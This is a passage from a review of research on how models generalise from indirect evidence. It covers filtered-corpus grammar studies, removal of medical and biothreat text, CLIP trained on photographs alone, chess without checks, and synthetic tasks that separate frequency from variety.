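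At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for the Wikipedia model's facts contained both names, and 35% for a model trained on the other corpus. In K-FAC's rankings for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences contained only one of the names. About a fifth were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to the rescaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short sentence. The ranking therefore reflects the method as well as the model, so the top sentences are not a reliable list of where the model learned a fact.

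### Learning a construction without examples of it

A sentence can be direct evidence, if it contains the tested item, or indirect evidence, if it helps without containing it. Linguists had already been studying this difference with filtered-corpus training. They delete every sentence with a certain construction, train a model on the rest and test whether it can still tell correct uses of the construction from incorrect ones.

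*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) did this with phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which put "a" before a plural. The corpus had about 100 million words, and a program found the construction in 2,448 sentences, or 0.02% of the total. A model passed a test item only if it scored the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions. One version swapped the adjective and number, and the other three each left out a word. Random guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

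Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% of the items right, and models trained without the construction got 47%. Models that only count sequences of two or four words got none right. The models trained without the construction also scored phrases such as "a blue five pencils" low, as people do, so they had learned some of the finer restrictions on the construction as well as its word order.

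The program could have missed some examples, though it found 17 of 18 in a hand-labelled sample. Misra and Mahowald tested how much 300 missed examples could matter by putting 300 of the phrases in an ungrammatical word order and deleting the rest. The models did not learn the ungrammatical order appreciably better than models that had never seen it, so a few hundred overlooked sentences are unlikely to explain the 47%.

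They then deleted related constructions to find out where the ability came from. The models rated the unseen phrases as less likely after training without phrases such as "a few days", or without sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural measurement as singular. Making adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" and "an" also had a large effect. Deleting phrases such as "the beautiful five days" had almost none, even though they most resemble the target. A random deletion as large as the largest targeted one did less damage than the targeted deletions that had large effects. The effects were much smaller when the corpus still contained direct examples.

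Misra and Mahowald also ran an experiment that helps show whether frequency or variety explains the correlations in counting studies. They split the direct examples into two halves of 1,224 sentences each, one with a wider range of words in the construction. Models trained on the more varied half generally assigned higher probabilities to new examples, though varying only the numbers made little difference. Variety therefore seems to help even when the number of examples stays the same, at least for this construction.

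*Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 15 constructions, using a Wikipedia corpus of about 83 million words. Removing the direct evidence for a construction generally had modest effects. This showed that models can learn these constructions from other text, but not which text they use.

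### A contrary result with invented words

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, found much weaker generalisation. Instead of deleting sentences, they added sentences containing invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia text, then trained small models on the result. They represented each invented word by an artificial tag that appeared nowhere else, written here as "wug". The added sentences gave three kinds of evidence for a test such as choosing "wug has devoted herself" over "wug has devoted himself":

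| Kind of evidence | Example added to the corpus |
|---|---|
| Direct | "wug has devoted herself" |
| Same structure, different words | "wug is painting herself" |
| Different structure and words | "wug judges her work" |

Direct evidence, with up to 100 sentences added per word, generally worked across the seven kinds of grammar tested. Sentences with the same structure but different words worked in only four of the seven, and more slowly. Sentences with a different structure rarely worked at all.

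In one case, adding evidence that an invented verb takes an object made the models less likely to accept sentences in which an object followed the verb. The added sentences had the form "every lion hunts what no prey can wug", where the object of "wug" is "what" and nothing follows the verb. Oba and colleagues suggest that the models had learned which words come next rather than how the sentence is structured.

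This result conflicts less with Misra and Mahowald's than it first seems to, because they tested a new arrangement of familiar words, while Oba and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the properties of a word it knew nothing about. An artificial tag also lacks the clues that real words carry. When Oba and colleagues used invented words that looked like English and took a plural "s", models got 81% to 91% right on three kinds of number agreement without any added sentences, compared with 47% to 62% with the tags. Oba and colleagues' models also trained on about a sixth as much text as Misra and Mahowald's.

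### Removing influential sentences for 15 constructions

Dai and colleagues combined influence scores with retraining so that they did not have to guess which related constructions matter. They used the 15 constructions and direct-evidence filters from Patil and colleagues' study. They trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their starting parameters. The test sentences came from BLiMP, a standard collection of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence.

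Influence functions need a measure that changes smoothly with the parameters. Accuracy does not, because a small change in a model's preference usually leaves its choice the same. Dai and colleagues therefore used this loss for each pair:

margin = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

loss = −log[1 ÷ (1 + e^−margin)]

A margin of 0 means the model has no preference and gives a loss of 0.69, while a margin of 3 gives a loss of 0.05. The measure therefore gives most weight to pairs on which the model is unsure or wrong.

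For each construction, they scored all the training sentences with EK-FAC, using up to 500 sentence pairs. They then selected the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that the filter had not marked as direct evidence, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained each model without these sentences, keeping the same starting parameters and order of text, and tested it on pairs not used for scoring. For comparison, they also retrained without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency.

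The table shows seven of the 15 constructions, with accuracy averaged over the five models.

| Correct and incorrect example | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | Influential sentences removed | Extra loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" / "who criticized Karen" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 44.4 |
| "Only Bill would ever complain" / "Even Bill" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% | 41.9 |
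| "No man has revealed more than 5 forks" / "at least 5 forks" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 40.1% | 32.4 |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" / "suffers" | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 12.3 |
| "Craig explored that grocery store" / "stores" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 8.6 |
| "There aren't many lights darkening" / "all lights" | 96.4% | 96.8% | 92.4% | 4.4 |
| "The dress crumples" / "dresses" | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 3.2 |

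Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every construction in every model, by a median of about 12 points. Removing the sentences for one construction lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, but closely related constructions affected each other more. For example, the noun must be singular in both "that store" and "that lucky guy", and removing the sentences for either kind of phrase lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

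This is good evidence that the scores pick out groups of sentences that matter, even if they can't measure the effect of any single sentence. The largest losses are harder to interpret. A model without the rule about "herself" would get about half of the pairs right, but the retrained models got only 6.3%, so they favoured the wrong sentence nearly every time. BLiMP generates its sentences from templates with a limited vocabulary, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for poorly learned constructions, removing the selected training sentences may only have changed how the models score those templates. For the five constructions on which the original models scored at least 90%, the extra loss was between 3 and 12 points.

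### Shared structure and shared words

Dai and colleagues considered whether the influential sentences simply contained the same words as the test. The BM25 similarity of these sentences to the test pairs was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random sentences. As a more direct check, they removed the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores, again leaving out direct evidence. This had little effect on most constructions, although accuracy fell by 8 points on one that the models had learned badly.

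Structure mattered more. Each filter identifies direct evidence by a set of conditions, such as a reflexive whose verb has a subject, and a sentence can meet only some of them. For the 11 constructions that allowed the comparison, the influential sentences met a larger share of the structural conditions than random ones did, by a median factor of 4.7. For example, one test sentence was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The influential sentences for that construction included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same agreement between subject and reflexive but no clause beginning with "who".

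Some of this evidence is classed as indirect only because of how the filters work. For example, the filter for agreement between "those" and a plural noun treats "It is not positioned to compete with those products" as indirect evidence because "products" is not on its list of nouns. Most people would call the sentence a direct example. The filters for three of the 15 constructions rely on word lists in this way, and all the filters depend on hand-written rules. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample of the selected sentences by hand, so the number of direct examples among them is unknown.

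Dai and colleagues also tested the effect of removing 60,000 direct examples, for the five constructions that had enough. For all five, this did less damage than removing the influential indirect sentences. This doesn't show that direct examples matter less, because they were chosen at random, while the indirect sentences were chosen for their high scores. The share of direct evidence removed also varied by construction, and was as low as 13% for one of them.

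The study's scale is another limit. Testing the rankings required 270 retrained models and used most of the total of about 5,700 GPU hours, which would be impractical for a large model. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which the text that influenced larger models shared fewer words with the query, so the kind of indirect evidence that matters may change with model size.

### Deleted items and new items

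A construction may not be new to a model even after every direct example has been deleted from its training corpus, because similar sentences can remain. Filtered-corpus studies are therefore not always a clean test of out-of-distribution generalisation, even though the researcher knows that the model never saw the construction. After Misra and Mahowald deleted 2,448 examples of the "a beautiful five days" construction, the corpus still had more than 60,000 sentences that treat measurements in a similar way. The models' success on the deleted construction is real generalisation, but it is closer to handling an unseen combination of familiar parts than an unseen domain.

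The same caution applies to larger deletions, such as removing all medical text, and to claims that a model has never seen something because a search for it finds nothing. To make an input more thoroughly unfamiliar, a researcher would have to remove the indirect evidence too. Misra and Mahowald did this for a few related constructions, and the models' scores for the target construction fell further. Dai and colleagues found indirect evidence without guessing what it was, but they left the direct evidence in the corpus. Their results show that other sentences help a model learn a construction, but not how well it would do without either kind of evidence.

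These experiments also weaken one argument that semantic skew leads to poor transfer. Models can learn a very rare construction if common constructions share its structure. Deleting the examples of the "a beautiful five days" construction lowered accuracy by 23 points, so composition clearly affected outputs, but the models remained far above chance. Grammar is unusually favourable to this kind of transfer because its rules apply across so many sentences.

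## Experiments that remove a whole domain

Some researchers have removed a whole subject, such as medicine, or a whole visual style, such as drawings, from the training data and then tested the resulting model on that domain. The performance gap between this model and one trained on the full corpus measures what the domain's own examples contribute. The filtered model's performance above chance is an upper limit on what transferred from the rest of the corpus, because some of it may come from examples the filter missed.

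### Defining and labelling medicine

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from FineWeb-Edu and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. They wanted to know whether developers can keep a model from acquiring a dangerous capability without damaging related ones. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for the dangerous capability, and biology was the related subject to preserve.

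They based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in three sets of exam questions. It includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and neurology. It excludes psychiatry, public health, epidemiology, pregnancy and non-medical genetics.

They labelled the text in three steps:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text. Other language models described the features and picked out those related to medicine. After discarding poorly described ones, Rathi and Radford had 600.
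2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then added neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the label would cover "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
3. They trained a much smaller classifier on a sample labelled in this way and ran it over the whole corpus.

The classifier disagreed with the labels from the first two steps on about 11% of tokens. Those labels also contain errors, so the classifier's true error rate is unknown.

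### Removing tokens and removing documents

Rathi and Radford compared three kinds of filtering. Document filtering discards every document that a second classifier marks as medical. Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the input but does not train the model to predict them. Token removal does not train the model to predict them either, and it replaces them with a placeholder in the input.

In training runs of models with 521 million parameters, the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced the models' ability to predict medical text by the same amount, filtering tokens harmed their ability to predict biology papers less than filtering documents did. This is because medical language is scattered across the corpus. The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents, but even in the 18% of documents that the document classifier marked as medical,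 only half of the tokens were medical. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical phrases in documents about other subjects.

### The effect of scale

To compare models of different sizes, Rathi and Radford calculated a slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well

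For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both figures grew with model size. The second is rough because it probably depends on extending a trend line below the smallest model in the main series, which had 61 million parameters. Compute in this kind of training grows with about the square of model size, so an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest models' compute would have around 22 million parameters.

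The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the models wrote free-form answers to health questions, another model judged those from token-filtered models to be correct 10 to 20 times less often than those from the unfiltered model. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one model described a cold as "a lack of heat". Another attributed botulism to bullying and social media. The models seem to have used the everyday meaning of "cold" in the first case and advice about other problems in the second.

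### Biology and other nearby subjects

Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology exam questions and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. Biology scores may have dropped because the classifier removed some biology text by mistake, or because medical text normally helps a model learn biology, which would be a case of transfer between subjects. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. More aggressive filtering made predictions worse in every subject.

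### Missing knowledge and later learning

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text related to biological threats and trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. On 1,076 questions about the subject, the filtered models scored at about chance when they rated each answer without the alternatives in the prompt. Their scores on general tests barely changed.

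Although the filtered models lacked knowledge of the subject, they did well when a question came with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. Their general ability to find an answer in a passage carried over to a subject that made up very little of their training data.

The models also remained resistant to learning the subject later, when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about it. This is slow compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but not necessarily compared with pretraining, because 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training text.

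Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied later learning more systematically. They trained models of chess, web text and several other kinds of sequence while withholding the training signal for one skill, then restored it. In chess, the skill was replying to check, an attack on the king that the player must answer. The chess models then learned it with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needs, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting a short warm-up on other data.

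The trained models learned faster at least partly because they had already learned something about replying to check from the rest of the games. To rule out a general gain in learning speed as the only cause, Marosi and Antal shuffled the labels of the moves to make an arbitrary rule that was equally hard for a new model to learn. The trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn this rule as the real one. A 7-billion-parameter language model regained ability in the programming language Rust in a similar way after a filter had removed 97% of the Rust text.

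This study helps explain why filtering has a larger effect on larger models. As a model improves, a skill's own examples contribute more relative to the rest of the corpus, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. But the filtered model also needs less data to catch up, so the growing slowdown that Rathi and Radford found is not evidence that larger models transfer less.

### Training on photographs alone

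Image researchers have asked a similar question about CLIP, which recognises drawings and paintings well even though many people had assumed that it learned mostly from photographs. An earlier study removed training images that closely resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions remained in that study's corpus, so the model had still trained on many images in the same styles as the test images.

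They made a stricter corpus from a 200-million-image version of LAION. One of them labelled 19,000 images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether the image kept fine texture. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and kept only the images classified with very high confidence. This left 57 million natural images, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions, called LAION-Rendition. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the standard tests. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on corpora of the same size.

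| Training images (57 million) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most of the rendition tests, the model trained without renditions scored about 40% as high as a model trained on a random sample. This ratio was similar for corpora of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. However, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

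Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in each corpus. Some objects are probably drawn more often than they are photographed, so part of the loss could come from missing objects rather than from the missing domain, although accuracy on natural images hardly changed.

Later work on CLIP fits this result. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP became less accurate on the test sets that differed most from ImageNet. This is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning may have erased what the model had learned about other styles.

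### When other styles help

A corpus of photographs lacks both the tested style and variety. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated these two factors in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models mostly on photographs and added images from DomainNet, a collection of 345 kinds of object in several styles. They then tested the models on 15 kinds, such as lions and tractors, in one style at a time.

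The first column of figures below is for models trained almost entirely on photographs. The second is for models also trained on the four other styles, and the third is for models trained on all five, including the test objects in the test style. Every model's training data included photographs of the test objects. The last column gives the share of the gap between the first and third columns that training on the four other styles closed.

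| Test style | Photographs only | With four other styles | With the test style too | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 20.3% | 27.4% | 36.6% | 44% |
| Sketch | 19.5% | 30.1% | 44.3% | 43% |
| Infographic | 11.8% | 13.6% | 18.8% | 26% |
| Quick doodle | 0.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% | 8% |
| Painting | 34.1% | 33.8% | 41.8% | None |

Adding a variety of other styles to the corpus therefore restored some of the lost accuracy on clipart and sketches, but none on paintings. Clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles helped little or slightly reduced accuracy.

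Training on a style with only some kinds of object can be worse for transfer than not training on that style. Models that had also trained on sketches of the other 330 kinds of object scored 28.1% on sketches of the 15 test objects, slightly below the 30.1% of models that had seen no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to classify every sketch as one of the 330. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

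Doodles were an extreme case. A model trained on doodles of some objects recognised new doodles of those objects 50.7% of the time, but recognised doodles of the 15 test objects only 1.7% of the time. Kempf and colleagues found that the model processed doodles with a more separate set of internal features than it used for other styles. This may be why training on photographs of lions helped it so little with doodles of lions.

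### Facts and styles

The text and image experiments remove different kinds of information, so their similar results do not mean the same thing. Many medical facts cannot be worked out from other text, so a chance score on a medical exam does not show a failure to generalise. A sketch of a lion keeps much of the shape that the model has seen in photographs, so losing half the accuracy on renditions is much better evidence of poor transfer.

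The nearest equivalent in language is the test in which O'Brien and colleagues gave the model an abstract, since it could apply a familiar skill to an unfamiliar subject. The model succeeded, but the test was also easier because the abstract contained the answer.

Kempf and colleagues also varied how diverse the rest of the corpus was. None of the medical and biological studies did this, for example by comparing a corpus covering many other sciences with one covering only a few. The direct evidence that wider coverage improves performance on a missing domain therefore comes from images, and even there the improvement depends on the domain.

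### Missed examples

Missed examples probably make the measured effect of filtering too small, but they can't explain much of the medical results, because the filtered models' exam scores were already close to chance. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the classifier's labels, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors reduced its effectiveness the most. They also cite the early model GPT-2, which learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

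Missed examples are a bigger problem for the 17.8% accuracy on renditions. In tests on hand-labelled images, 95% to 98% of the images the classifier labelled natural were natural. At that rate, 1 to 3 million of the 57 million images in LAION-Natural would be something else. Many of these may be ambiguous rather than clear drawings, but a fairly small number of renditions is enough to raise accuracy substantially. Some of the 17.8% could therefore come from renditions left in the training data, and the true transfer could be lower.

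Kempf and colleagues found a clearer case of leakage when they used CC12M, a corpus of about 10 million images, as their main source of photographs. CC12M contains many sketches and clipart images. The model meant to see only photographs scored 48.3% on sketches, compared with 19.6% for a model trained on the original, smaller source. CC12M's greater size may also have raised the score, so the whole difference can't be attributed to leakage.

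### The size of the corpus

Most of these studies rule out a smaller corpus as the main explanation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared corpora of equal size. Kempf and colleagues used corpora of similar size, although the one with only photographs was slightly smaller. O'Brien and colleagues made up for the deleted documents by repeating a little of the remaining text. For medicine, losing even half of the training tokens could not plausibly cause a 7,000-fold slowdown.

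Studies of unseen combinations also suggest that the variety of training data matters separately from its size. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that image generators handled new combinations better when trained on more distinct combinations, and that the number of distinct combinations mattered more than the total number of images. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) found that less varied training data raised accuracy on familiar combinations but lowered it on unfamiliar ones.

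Model size may matter more when training runs longer. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models trained for long enough can benefit even from text that developers normally discard as low quality. The study covers filtering by quality rather than by subject, but it gives some reason to doubt that filtering would be equally harmless to general ability at every scale.

### Boundaries drawn by a classifier

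Even a perfect classifier would remove only the text its definition covers. The models trained without medicine could still learn from text about epidemics, pregnancy and mental illness. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier targets medical knowledge, and that text without any may still improve medical ability. Indirect evidence causes the same problem in studies of grammar.

Filters also remove text from outside the target domain. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of its target, but 56% of what it removed was something else. Results from a model trained on such filtered data therefore partly reflect the loss of text on neighbouring subjects. Because filters miss some target text and remove other text, "trained without medicine" means "trained with very little text that this classifier calls medical".

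A program can determine exactly whether a chess game contains a check, so every game with one can be excluded from the training data. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games without checks, then tested them on positions with the king in check. Among the legal replies, the models' first choice was the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models whose training games included checks. They were worse at telling which replies were legal. This was tested with pairs of positions and two moves, where one move was legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. The smallest model trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained with checks.

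The models did transfer to check, which was absent from their training data, and this transfer increased with model size. But most of the rules that apply in check also apply in the rest of chess. For example, a king may never move onto an attacked square, so the models could have learned that rule without seeing a check.

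## Artificial languages in which the experimenter sets the skew

Artificial languages give researchers the same control over a whole corpus that Marosi and Antal had over checks in chess. An artificial language here is a set of rules for generating sequences of tokens. The researcher who writes the rules can know how often every token and pairing occurs and which continuation is correct, so there are no missed examples or mislabelled documents. The models are also small enough to train at many levels of skew, whereas a study of web text might include only two. However, it is difficult to show that results from invented data apply to text that people wrote.

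### A rule and a biased vocabulary

In Li and Webb's pattern task, each prompt has five tokens. The first three follow either ABA or ABB, and the last two begin a sequence that the model must finish by the same rule. With ordinary words as tokens, the prompts could look like this:

- "cat pen cat sun box" follows ABA, so the next token is "sun".
- "cat pen pen sun box" follows ABB, so the next token is "box".

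Every prompt uses four different tokens drawn at random, and the two rules are equally common, so in unbiased data no single token helps predict which rule applies. The main models had 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. In the bias experiment, they trained on 5 million prompts.

Role-token bias is the share of the vocabulary that appears in only one role during training. With 100 tokens and a bias of 50%, 25 tokens appear only as A, 25 appear only as B and the other 50 can appear as either. Li and Webb trained models at five levels of bias from 0% to 100%. The ordinary test uses new prompts that keep tokens in their training roles. The reversed test keeps the same rules but swaps the roles, so tokens the model has seen only as A now appear as B and vice versa.

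### Why a table of roles fails the reversed test

At full bias, a model can get every training prompt right without comparing any tokens. Suppose that "cat" and "sun" have appeared only as A, and "pen" and "box" only as B. The model could store this as a table and follow two steps:

1. Look up the usual role of the third token.
2. If it is A, output the fourth token. If it is B, output the fifth.

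| Test | Prompt | Usual role of third token | Answer from the table | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ABA | cat pen cat sun box | A | sun | sun |
| Ordinary, ABB | cat pen pen sun box | B | box | box |
| Reversed, ABA | pen cat pen box sun | B | sun | box |
| Reversed, ABB | pen cat cat box sun | A | box | sun |

The table gives the wrong answer to every reversed prompt, although the model has learned all the tokens and both rules. A model that checks whether the third token matches the first or the second gets all four prompts right. Neither method makes errors on fully biased training data, so training on that data can't favour the matching method over the table.

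Passing the reversed test does not quite prove that a model has learned the rule. A model could use the table twice, first to look up the third token's usual role and then to choose whichever of the last two tokens usually has that role. In the reversed test, its two mistakes would cancel and it would be right every time. This is a reason to examine the model's internals as well as its answers.

### The flip rate

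Li and Webb did this by changing the model's internal activity. For each position in the prompt, a model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Average these numbers at the third token over 1,000 prompts that follow ABA, and separately over 1,000 that follow ABB.
2. Take a new ABA prompt. At its third token, subtract the ABA average and add the ABB average in every layer.
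3. Check whether the model now gives the answer that would be correct under ABB.

They also did the reverse for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model switches to the other rule's answer. Because the averages come from prompts with other tokens, a high flip rate suggests that the model represents the rule the same way regardless of the tokens. Li and Webb call this a symbolic mechanism.

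As bias rose from 0% to 100%, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the ordinary test stayed close to its maximum. The ordinary test therefore gave no sign that the models had learned the task in different ways. Other kinds of variety in the training data also raised the flip rate:

| What varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | Most varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
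| Role-token bias | All tokens in one role | Near 0% | All tokens in both roles | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules | 5% | 10 rules | 95% |
| Distinct training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |

Two of these comparisons are harder to interpret than the others. The ten rules were five-token patterns, such as ABCBB, so the prompts were longer as well as more varied. The models trained on 200 prompts also failed the ordinary test, which means they had memorised the prompts and not just the tokens' roles.

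### When full bias does no harm

With 100 tokens and two rules, fully biased models failed the reversed test, but models with larger vocabularies passed it at every level of bias. The most likely reason is that a lookup table needs an entry for each token, which makes it easy to learn for 100 tokens but hard for 10,000, whereas a model has to learn to compare tokens only once.

The pattern was similar in a much simpler network without attention, the component that lets a language model relate one token to another. It also failed the reversed test with 100 tokens and high bias, and passed it perfectly with 10,000 tokens at any bias. The failure therefore doesn't seem to be specific to one architecture.

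Training time and model size also affected the flip rate, which Li and Webb generally measured when a model first reached 95% accuracy. With 50 tokens, the main model's flip rate was zero at that point and rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A model with about half a million parameters took longer to learn the task but already had a flip rate of 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that this model was too small to store the statistical solution. If so, larger models are not necessarily less prone to shortcuts, since they have more room to store them.

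They also tested whether models can link a name to a description, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the next token is "tall". Full bias here means that some tokens appear only as names and the rest only as descriptions. It lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%, even with a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens. A more varied vocabulary therefore does not remove every effect of bias on how a model solves a task.

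*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves mathematically that a similar switch occurs in a shallow model. When the distances between repeated tokens in the training sequences vary enough, the model learns to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, which works on new sequences. When the distances vary too little, the model learns to copy from a fixed position and fails on new sequences.

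### Facts in varied contexts

Frequency and variety usually rise together in web text, but Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, built training data that separates them. Each of their 100 facts is an arbitrary pair of tokens, standing in for a pair like Paris and France. Each training sequence has 50 tokens and contains one fact, with the first token of the pair among the first 25 and the second among the last 25. Three filler tokens, repeated, take up the other 48 positions.

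The context around each fact comes from ten templates. Each template fixes the positions of the two fact tokens and the probability that each filler token follows another. The experimenters set the diversity level, which is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training. At 0.1 a fact appears in one template, and at 0.9 it appears in nine. Each fact appears about the same number of times in total at every level.

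The model then receives the first half of a sequence and has to generate the second. In the out-of-distribution test, the fact appears in a template it was never paired with during training. The training data included both the fact and the template, so only their combination is new.

All the models eventually recalled the facts perfectly in their training templates, but this usually took longer at higher diversity. Results in new templates depended on how the templates differed from one another. The table shows the results at the lowest diversity levels, roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

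| What differed between templates | Recalling the fact | Putting it in the right position | Producing the right filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler probabilities only | Slightly delayed | Unaffected | Got worse with long training |
| Positions only | Failed | Slow or failed | Unaffected |
| Both | Failed | Slow or failed | Got worse with long training |

Low variety therefore limited transfer in some conditions and barely affected it in others. When every template put the fact in the same place, the model could find it by position, and one context was almost enough for transfer. The ICML 2026 summary of *Facts in Stats* attributes the failures to the model tying a fact to the few contexts in which it appeared.

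The best level of diversity also depended on how long the models trained. After about 3,000 steps, models trained on data of intermediate diversity recalled the most facts in new templates. By 16,000 steps, those trained on high-diversity data had caught up, while those trained on very low-diversity data had improved little. One-layer and ten-layer models showed the same failure at very low diversity, although the larger ones learned faster. Behnia and colleagues conclude that capacity can't make up for a lack of varied contexts.

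The low-diversity models were capable of a solution that generalises and would have fitted their training data equally well, but training didn't produce it. To locate the problem, Behnia and colleagues took parts of a model trained at high diversity, froze them inside a new model and trained the rest at low diversity. The parts that mattered most for recall were the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token, and the unembeddings, the lists used to score each token as a possible output. Transferring both restored much of the recall in new templates, but transferring only one did not.

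Behnia and colleagues' result is some of the clearest evidence that variety matters separately from frequency, and it fits Misra and Mahowald's similar result for a grammatical construction. However, all the facts in a given corpus appeared in equally varied contexts, whereas in web text famous facts appear in many contexts and obscure ones in few. The study leaves open whether a model can learn from the famous facts how to use the obscure ones.

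### Symbols that never appear in training

A harder test uses tokens that the model has never seen. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained models with 60 to 75 million parameters on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" The problems had up to 20 symbols and 40 rules. The model wrote out its reasoning, adding one new fact at a time, and then answered yes or no. The researchers drew each problem's symbols at random from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 tokens. For the tests, they used as symbols another 100 tokens that were in the vocabulary but never in the training data.

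All the models did well with familiar symbols. Standard models failed if even one symbol was new, however many symbols they had trained on. They had learned never to output the unseen tokens, so their reasoning left those tokens out or used familiar symbols instead. Most errors were answers of "no" when the correct answer was "yes", because the model never wrote down the fact it needed.

When several symbols were new, the model also had trouble telling them apart. The embeddings of the unseen tokens had collapsed, meaning that they had become almost identical during training. (These models use the same list of numbers for a token's embedding and its unembedding.) An unseen token is never the right answer, so training pushes down the scores of all such tokens in much the same way. Many training procedures also apply weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so shrinks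 the differences between them. For two unseen tokens, Lazić and colleagues prove that:

distance after a step ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × distance before it

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, η is the learning rate, r is the largest possible size of the model's final internal output, and p is the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. As the model learns that these tokens never occur, p approaches zero. Once r²p is less than λ, the bracket is below 1 and the two tokens move closer together at every step.

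The proof covers ordinary gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a more complicated procedure. In those experiments the unseen tokens became much more alike than the seen ones even without weight decay, when the formula predicts no shrinking. The collapse is well established as an observation, but the proof explains only part of it.

Lazić and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Remedy | One new symbol | All symbols new |
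|---|---|---|
| Copy attention, a shortcut that lets the model copy a token from the prompt to the output | Worked, but lasted to the end of training only with 9,600 training symbols | Failed |
| Freezing the embeddings at their random starting values | Worked | Worked, and better with copy attention |
| Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps throughout training | Worked with enough training symbols, copy attention or both | Same |
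| Resetting them only in the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Needed copy attention and more than 150 training symbols | Same |

Widening the range of symbols in the corpus was therefore not enough without also changing the model or the training procedure. Freezing the embeddings is the most reliable remedy, but it made predictions considerably worse when Lazić and colleagues trained small models on the web text of C4. Copy attention improved predictions slightly but can't solve the problem alone.

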